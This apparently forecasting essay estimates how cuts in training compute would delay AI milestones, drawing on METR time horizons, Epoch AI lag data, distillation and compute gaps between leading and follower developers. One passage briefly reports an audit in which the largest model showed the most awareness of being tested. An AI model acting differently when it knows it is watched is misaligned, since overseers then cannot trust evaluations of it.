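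If reinforcement learning needs compute, the delay for programming gets longer. Suppose that of the 2.0 units a year, 0.6 came from better methods and 1.4 from a hundredfold yearly increase in reinforcement learning compute. Each OOM of that compute then adds 0.7 units. No developer can keep up that rate, so suppose reinforcement learning compute grows fivefold a year from now on, like the rest of training compute. Programming then improves by 1.79 units a year, with 0.7 from pretraining compute, 0.49 from reinforcement learning compute and 0.6 from better methods.

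A tenfold cut in all compute now subtracts 1.7 units, one from pretraining and 0.7 from reinforcement learning. The delay is 1.7 / 1.79 = 0.95 years, almost as long as the delay for judging proposals. If the developer cuts only pretraining, the delay is 1 / 1.79 = 0.56 years.

Kaplan expects developers to make that kind of substitution if someone limits their pretraining, applying very heavy reinforcement learning to smaller and cheaper base models. A developer short of chips has a similar incentive. But the resulting model may differ from the planned one in ways that a capability score doesn't measure. Anthropic gave four models of different sizes the same post-training and then audited them for misaligned behavior. The smallest, Haiku 5.5, scored 3.19 and the largest, Fable 5.2, scored 2.67, where lower is better. Kaplan calls this result preliminary, partly because Fable 5.2 also showed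 the most awareness of being tested. If the pattern is real, a milestone that requires a model to behave as its developer intends will be delayed longer than one that requires only skill.

A developer can also let its models reason for longer when people use them, which shifts the need for compute from training to inference, the running of finished models. Much of what reinforcement learning adds is the ability to make good use of a long chain of reasoning, so getting the full benefit takes extra compute for every answer. If ten times as much reasoning is worth half an OOM of training compute on some task, a developer that lost one OOM could make up for it with a hundred times as much reasoning. It might do that to prove a theorem, but not for a product with a hundred million users, especially if it has only a tenth of the chips it would otherwise have had.

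A milestone should therefore state a spending limit for each attempt. METR's time horizon partly addresses this problem, because METR gave models enough tokens on its own tasks for their performance to level off. A developer can't reach a milestone defined by that measure sooner just by buying more tokens.

### Differences between domains

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) compared how fast AI improves at different kinds of work by applying the time horizon method to nine existing benchmarks, mostly using scores that others had already published. In science questions, competition mathematics and programming, the best models had horizons of 50 to just over 200 minutes, and the horizons doubled every two to six months. Those horizon lengths are long out of date, but the contrasts with other domains are still informative.

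On tests in which a model operates a computer through its screen or a web browser, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter than in programming. They grew about as fast, so computer use was roughly two years behind. Poor tools may be one reason. In one of these tests, inaccurate mouse clicks accounted for 75% of the failures examined. Self-driving improved much more slowly, with the horizon of Tesla's system doubling about every 20 months.

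METR warned that each of these results is noisy. For several benchmarks it had only a model's overall score, so it had to assume how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. For Mock AIME, one of its two competition mathematics tests, it estimated how long people need for each question from the exam's format instead of timing them. On some video tests, models did almost as well on long videos as on short ones, so a time horizon made little sense.

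The delay from a compute cut depends on the share of a domain's progress that comes from growing training compute, not on how fast the domain improves. If that share is half in both self-driving and mathematics, a tenfold cut delays both by 1.43 × 0.5 = 0.71 years, even though mathematics improves several times as fast. METR measured only the total speed in each domain, so its growth rates can't be converted into delays without an estimate of that share.

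A permanent slowdown in compute growth does delay lagging tasks more. In the running example, a slowdown that starts now makes the wait for every milestone 51% longer. If a programming milestone is one year away and the equivalent milestone in computer use is three years away, the first is delayed by about six months and the second by about eighteen.

Even within software, equal proportional increases in time horizon may not be equally hard to achieve. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) recalculated METR's results for 26 AI models on 228 tasks, without assuming that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of the time humans take. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for AI. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

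This could affect the earlier estimate that each OOM of compute multiplies the horizon by 2.8. If some of the open models behind that estimate were in the easy stretch, an OOM will multiply the horizon by a smaller factor at several hours than it did at several minutes. The ratio of a to r may not change if the other inputs lose effect to the same degree. But a milestone would still be further away, so any lasting slowdown would delay it longer.

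Epoch AI found that progress sped up on three measures, including a mathematics index, but not on WeirdML. This is newer evidence that r differs between kinds of test. However, Epoch AI has only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a modest acceleration there.

Suppose that reinforcement learning doubled progress on the mathematics tests, from 1.18 to 2.36 OOMs of effective compute a year, but left progress on WeirdML at 1.18. If these rates continue after a tenfold cut in training compute, the cut delays mathematics by about five months and WeirdML by about ten. A forecaster who applied the faster mathematics rate to an unfamiliar kind of task would predict only half the true delay.

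Tasks may also differ in how much they reward long outputs. This follows from a hypothesis that METR researchers proposed in a December 2026 note to explain why OpenAI's loss curve bends in 2026 and the capability indexes don't. According to Techkoll, they think the balance between good pretraining and good use of additional output has varied among OpenAI's models. Both Epoch AI's index and METR's own allow a model as much output as is useful, so a model can score well through either strength.

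Their idea would be fairly easy to test. If it is right, scores on tests that allow only short answers should follow the loss curve more closely, including the break in 2026. Lost pretraining should also cause the longest delays on those tests.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. This fits Epoch AI's warning that the three measures that sped up cover mostly programming and mathematics. So r is probably smaller for open-ended work. The delay may still be shorter than in the example of judging proposals, because an OOM of training compute may also add less on open-ended tasks. Nobody has published a good estimate of a for these tasks, which are hard to measure and to train on because they lack reliable scores.

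### Milestones that need several skills

Many milestones that people care about require several abilities. An AI that runs a research project from start to finish has to write the code and judge which experiments are worth doing. AI reaches such a milestone only when it gains the last of the abilities required.

Suppose programming and judging proposals would both reach the required level in two years. After the tenfold cut, programming takes 2.37 years and judging proposals takes 3.0, so the milestone is a year late. An index that averages the two skills falls by one unit and then grows by (2.7 + 1.0) / 2 = 1.85 units a year, which would put the delay at only 0.54 years, or six and a half months.

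Most indexes contain more programming and mathematics than judgment. With nine tests that behave like programming and one that behaves like judging proposals, the average grows by 2.53 units a year and the apparent delay is under five months, but the milestone is still a year late. The error is larger under the slowdown, where the two-skill index gives a delay of 0.55 years and the milestone slips by 1.33 years.

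Uncertainty about how long each skill will be delayed can also increase the expected delay of the milestone. Suppose a milestone needs five skills, all due on the same date, and the cut delays each by either 0.37 years or 1.0 year with equal probability. The expected delay for any one skill is 0.69 years. But if the five delays are independent, the chance that all the skills have the shorter delay is only 3%, so the expected delay for the milestone is 0.98 years.

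An average index understates the delay when the last skill to arrive depends on training compute more than the average skill does. In other cases it can overstate the delay. If judging proposals had been due in one year and programming in two, the cut would move them to 2.0 and 2.37 years. Programming would still arrive last, so the milestone would be 0.37 years late, which is less than the 0.54 years from the two-skill index.

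There is some reason to expect that. Reinforcement learning has sped up progress on the skills it suits, so those skills will tend to be ready first. The last skills to arrive are more likely to be those that a developer has few ways to improve without a better base model.

The exception is a skill that compute hardly helps either, which can be the slowest to improve and still be among the least delayed. A nurse's skills, for example, may depend more on data about physical care, which few developers have. If an OOM of compute adds only 0.1 units to such a skill and everything else adds 0.3 units a year, the tenfold cut delays it by 0.1 / (0.07 + 0.3) = 0.27 years.

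METR also argues that when AI automates its own research, or the economy at large, will probably depend on progress in the last skills to be automated. It says its nine benchmarks contain little of what managers and nurses do, though these are the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* compares the time horizon to what a new hire or an outside contractor could do without an experienced employee's knowledge of the project. So even within software, a milestone such as "does the work of a senior engineer" needs at least one skill that the time horizon doesn't measure.

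People can temporarily supply skills that an AI lacks. If a laboratory's AI writes code well but chooses experiments badly, staff can choose the experiments, and the laboratory gets much of the benefit before the AI can run a project alone. The date when AI speeds up research by a given amount therefore depends mostly on the skills that improve faster, and a compute cut may delay it by months. The laboratory needs its staff until the AI acquires the skill that improves slowest, which the same cut could delay by a year or more.

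## Checking the answer against developers that had less compute

The AI industry has never lost nine tenths of its compute, so nobody can test the formula against such a cut. But some developers have long had much less compute than the leaders. A follower whose compute is a tenth of the leader's and grows at the same rate is in the same position as a developer some time after a one-off tenfold cut. In the running example, the follower should reach each level of ability about ten months after the leader.

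The obvious followers to study are Chinese developers, who have limited access to the best chips because of US export controls, and developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download. The two groups overlap because many Chinese companies publish their models' weights.

### How much less compute the followers have

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) puts the gap between these developers and the leaders at roughly tenfold. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Z.ai (also called Zhipu AI) combined, and OpenAI spent even more. The two Chinese developers therefore had, on average, less than a twentieth of Anthropic's budget each, a gap of at least 1.3 OOMs.

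National totals show a smaller gap. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72% of AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, a ratio of about 7, or 0.86 OOMs. These totals include chips that serve customers, and smuggling makes China's share hard to measure. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smuggled chips made up about a third of China's compute through 2025. A forecaster who left out all of these chips would overstate the gap by 0.18 OOMs and the predicted lag by almost two months.

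The test also requires both sides' compute to grow at the same rate. Epoch AI guesses, with low confidence, that the overall compute gap has not changed much, although the gap in training compute has grown somewhat. The overall gap may soon widen. Epoch AI estimates that the Chinese chipmaker Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps around 1% by 2028 if it can't get foreign memory chips.

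### How many months behind they are

Epoch AI found in May that, since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Its previous estimate, from October 2025, was three months. Epoch AI also reports that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen months. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates an open-weight lag of 4.4 months on METR's time horizon.

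Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used another index, from the testing company Artificial Analysis. He counted back from each open-weight release to the first public closed model that had scored at least as high. The best open-weight model in early December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4. By December 3 it was 93 days behind. The lag grows every day until the developer releases something better, so it is shortest on release day.

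The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 175 days behind at release, even though Amazon is one of five companies that together hold an estimated 71% of the world's AI compute. Amazon may have used very little of its share on Ergo, but the example shows that the company with more chips doesn't always have the better model.

Counting back to the first better model also makes lags look shorter. Kimi K2.5 scored 148.2 on Epoch AI's index in January 2026. OpenAI's o3, from April 2025, scored 147.3, and GPT-5, from August 2025, scored 150.0. Counting back to GPT-5 gives a lag of under six months, but linear interpolation between the two OpenAI models suggests the frontier passed 148.2 in late May, which makes the lag eight months. The scores are also uncertain. Epoch AI's range for Kimi K2.5 is 145.1 to 154.6, a span equal to more than seven months of progress at 15 points a year.

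All these lags are backward-looking. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 distinguishes them from the forward-looking gap, the time the follower will take to reach the leader's present level. The two are equal if both developers progress at the same rate. If the follower is one OOM behind and its training compute grows threefold a year instead of fivefold, the backward-looking gap is still 10 months, but the forward-looking gap is almost 13.

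### Predicted and observed lags

The table compares these lags with the formula's predictions at two growth rates: the running example's 1.18 OOMs a year, and the 2.2 OOMs a year inferred earlier from the recent growth of the time horizon. For Z.ai, the observed lags come from two models on Epoch's index. GLM-5.1 matched GPT-5's score eight months later, and GLM-5 came close to o3's score ten months later.

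| Follower | Compute gap | Predicted lag at 1.18 OOMs a year (months) | Predicted lag at 2.2 OOMs a year (months) | Observed lag (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese developers as a group | 7-fold | 9 | 5 | 7 on average since 2023 |
| Best open-weight models | About 10-fold | 10 | 5 | 4 on Epoch's index, 4.4 on the time horizon |
| Z.ai | Over 20-fold | Over 13 | Over 7 | 8 and 10 |

The observed lags are shorter than the formula predicts with the older growth rate, and fairly close to what it predicts with the recent one. This mildly supports the formula, which at least gives lags of months rather than weeks or decades. But with two growth rates, almost any lag between five and ten months would have seemed to support it.

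The middle row also understates how far a single follower lags, because the best open-weight model at any time is the best from several competing developers. Z.ai's longer lags better indicate how a single company with little compute performs.

Individual training runs fit the running example much less well. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 took 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP, a figure it labels speculative, and that Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 × 10^24, about an eleventh as much. Kimi K2.5 nearly matched GPT-5 within six months. This comparison needs a different divisor because it sets the follower's run against the leader's earlier run, not against what the leader was training by January 2026. The divisor should count only progress from sources other than training compute, since only that progress can let a model match an earlier one with less compute. The running example puts that progress at threefold a year, so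 making up an elevenfold difference should take 2.2 years.

If other sources instead add 1.5 OOMs a year (the recent 2.2 minus the 0.7 from fivefold growth in training compute), it should take eight and a half months, close to the eight months on the straight line between o3 and GPT-5. The result still depends on which leader one picks. xAI's Grok 4 scored slightly lower than Kimi K2.5, even though, by another speculative estimate, it took 5 × 10^26 FLOP, 86 times as much. Epoch AI thinks Grok 4 was probably inefficient for its size.

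### Why followers may lag less than predicted

A follower can copy methods that the leader had to discover. After OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, several labs built their own within months, sometimes with several times less training compute. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release. Even without details, developers who hear that something works know that it is worth trying.

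Epoch AI doubts that copied methods alone can make up for a tenfold gap in compute. A follower that understood a new method immediately would still need perhaps three months for a new training run. Leaders can also learn from followers by reading the papers of developers such as DeepSeek.

Developers loosely call training on another model's outputs distillation. It helps followers more than the leader, because the leader has no stronger model to learn from. Smaller Qwen2.5 models trained on the outputs of DeepSeek's R1 needed several times less pretraining compute to reach a given score on a science test, and orders of magnitude less on a mathematics test. About 4 billion tokens of output can be enough to distill R1. Anthropic has accused MiniMax, DeepSeek and Moonshot of distilling Claude, and MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens of Claude's output.

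Epoch AI guesses that distillation reduces the compute a follower needs several-fold across a broad range of abilities. If the reduction is threefold, a tenfold gap shrinks to an effective gap of 0.52 OOMs, and the predicted lag falls from ten months to just over five. Distillation could therefore explain most of the difference between the running example and the observed lags, even without faster growth.

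Distillation works less well when the student is much smaller than the teacher. On a competition mathematics test, R1 scored 80%, a distilled model with 32 billion parameters scored 73%, and one with 1.5 billion scored 29%. Followers still need their own reinforcement learning to make models reason well in many settings.

Tuning to benchmarks can shorten the measured lag without making a model more useful. Epoch AI suspects that distilled models are especially prone to this. Lags are longer on some less familiar tests. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture. In hacking, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts the best open-weight model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind in October 2026. The UK government's AI institute had estimated four to seven months in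 August, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

If tuning explains the whole difference, the measured lag is two or three months shorter than the true lag. But hacking and spatial reasoning may depend more on training compute than the average benchmark does, or Chinese developers may have worked on them less.

### Why they may lag more

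A follower usually has less research compute as well. If its algorithms depended entirely on its own experiments, a tenfold gap in all compute would eventually put it 17 months behind in the running example. The average lags are all shorter than that, so followers must get many of their ideas elsewhere or be growing much faster than the example assumes.

A company that can learn from the leaders should need fewer experiments and use a larger share of its compute on final training runs, so Epoch AI looked at how companies divide their compute. MiniMax does use a larger share on final runs, but Z.ai doesn't, and Epoch AI calls the evidence inconclusive because the comparison covers only three companies. Both Chinese companies still use much more compute on experiments than on final runs, so copying has not removed their need to do research.

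Leaders also have advantages that come with money. Early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, after adjusting for the cost of living. Leaders can also run more copies of the best AI systems in their own research, an advantage that Epoch AI expects to matter more in the next few years. These advantages would make followers lag further behind than their shortage of training compute alone would.

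The real lag may also be longer than public releases suggest, because, as Raschka notes, companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. If a leader finishes a model three months before releasing it and a follower releases its own as soon as it is finished, a public lag of four months means a real lag of seven.

### Whether better efficiency closes the gap

Cheaper chips and better algorithms let developers with small budgets train models that once only the richest could afford. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) explains why these developers don't necessarily catch up with the leader. Greater efficiency has an access effect, which lets more developers reach a given level of performance, and a performance effect, which raises the level each developer can reach. The leader also benefits from the performance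 effect, so it can move on to new abilities while others reach the old ones.

Pilz and colleagues imagine three groups: large investors that advance the frontier, secondary actors with substantial budgets, and actors with very little compute, such as academics. A model gains "Capability X" once its performance passes a fixed level. Suppose an academic group in the running example has a thousandth of the leader's compute and a fixed budget, so it gains only from algorithms that improve threefold a year and chips that improve 1.4-fold a year. It gets Capability X 4.8 years after the leader, which by then has gained another 5.7 OOMs of effective compute.

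This assumes that every improvement reaches every developer and helps them all equally. But some algorithms help large runs more, as earlier sections described, and companies keep some improvements secret. Both would lengthen the followers' lags.

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, reach a more hopeful conclusion for followers. They compare a leader whose spending grows 3.57-fold a year with a "meek" developer that spends $1,000 on every training run. Chips improve 1.4-fold a year and algorithms 2.8-fold, for both. With the scaling law L = 1.7 + 1070 × C^(-0.155), where C is now effective compute, the gap in pretraining loss is:

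loss gap = 1070 × (C_follower^(-0.155) − C_leader^(-0.155))

Both terms shrink toward zero as compute grows, so the gap must eventually close, even though the leader's compute advantage keeps growing. The gap first widens because the developers start with equal compute. It is largest after ln(G_l / G_f) / (0.155 × (G_l − G_f)) = 3.3 years, where G_l = 2.64 and G_f = 1.37 are the continuous growth rates of the leader's and follower's effective compute. With the much smaller exponent of an older scaling law, the gap peaks after about a decade.

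The lag in time behaves differently. Under the same assumptions, the next table shows the loss gap and how long ago the leader reached the follower's current loss.

| Years since they had equal compute | Gap in loss | Follower's lag (years) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.12 | 0.5 |
| 3.3 | 0.20 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 4.8 |
| 20 | 0.01 | 9.6 |

After 20 years, the two models predict text almost equally well, but the follower is almost ten years behind. A shrinking gap in loss is therefore not evidence that the delay is shrinking. Gundlach and colleagues show that later delays may matter less if both models do what people want almost equally well.

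Their real-world evidence for convergence is limited. On a difficult multiple-choice test, the best models priced at $0.50 to $1 per million tokens had quickly approached the best models overall. But that is the price of using a model, which may have been very expensive to train. For training compute, they had to use parameter count as a rough proxy, and the gap seemed constant or growing. They also doubt that the model applies to reinforcement learning, which can teach skills that predicting human text does not require.

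*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), a later paper whose authors include the same three, narrows the conclusion. The gap must close on any measure with an upper limit, such as the percentage of correct answers on a test. On a measure without one, the gap closes only if the measure grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute. METR's time horizon grows much faster than that, so the leader's advantage in task length persists.

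Suppose a leader's time horizon stays 2.8 times as long as a follower's, as a steady tenfold gap in training compute implies, and each fails at its own constant rate per minute of task length. When the leader completes 90% of one-hour tasks, the follower completes 74%. When the leader completes 99%, the follower completes 97%. The follower is ten months behind in both cases, but in the second a user with one-hour tasks sees hardly any difference. A user who wants the longest possible task done sees the same difference in both. A forecaster should therefore measure lags on tests that neither developer has nearly mastered, since small errors in high scores can make a lag seem to vanish.

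The paper also warns that convergence may take a long time and that leaders can pull further ahead in the meantime. Some abilities, such as guiding a novice through a dangerous procedure, matter once they cross a fixed threshold. For these, the paper argues that restricting compute only delays a rival whose effective compute keeps growing.

### If the whole industry loses compute

Dividing the observed lags by the compute gaps gives a delay of roughly four to eight months per OOM. If one developer loses compute and its rivals don't, this range may be a better guide than the running example's ten months, because the developer could copy its rivals as today's followers do.

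If every developer loses compute together, none of them can copy a method that another company has already shown to work, or train on the outputs of a stronger model. They would still have the models they trained before the cut, which could help them train models of about the same ability with less compute. That would help them regain earlier capabilities faster, but it would help much less with a milestone that no model had reached. Developers could also still tune their models to benchmarks, which would make the models look better than they are.

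Other sources of progress, such as academic research and cheaper chips, would remain. But rivals would produce fewer new ideas, so the estimates that include lost research (up to 17 months for a lasting tenfold cut) become more relevant, and four to eight months looks more like a rough minimum.

How far the delay would exceed that minimum depends on why followers keep up so well. If they do it by copying leaders, the industry as a whole could not recover the same way. If recent progress needs less training compute than the older estimates assumed, the industry would recover quickly too. Epoch AI points out that leaders could keep their most powerful models to themselves or to selected customers. If the followers' lag then rose sharply, that would suggest they had relied heavily on distillation.

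Today's followers have less compute than the leaders, but their compute budgets have grown along with the leaders'. Their lags therefore give some support to the conversion for a one-off cut, and almost none for a credit squeeze that holds down the whole industry's growth for years.
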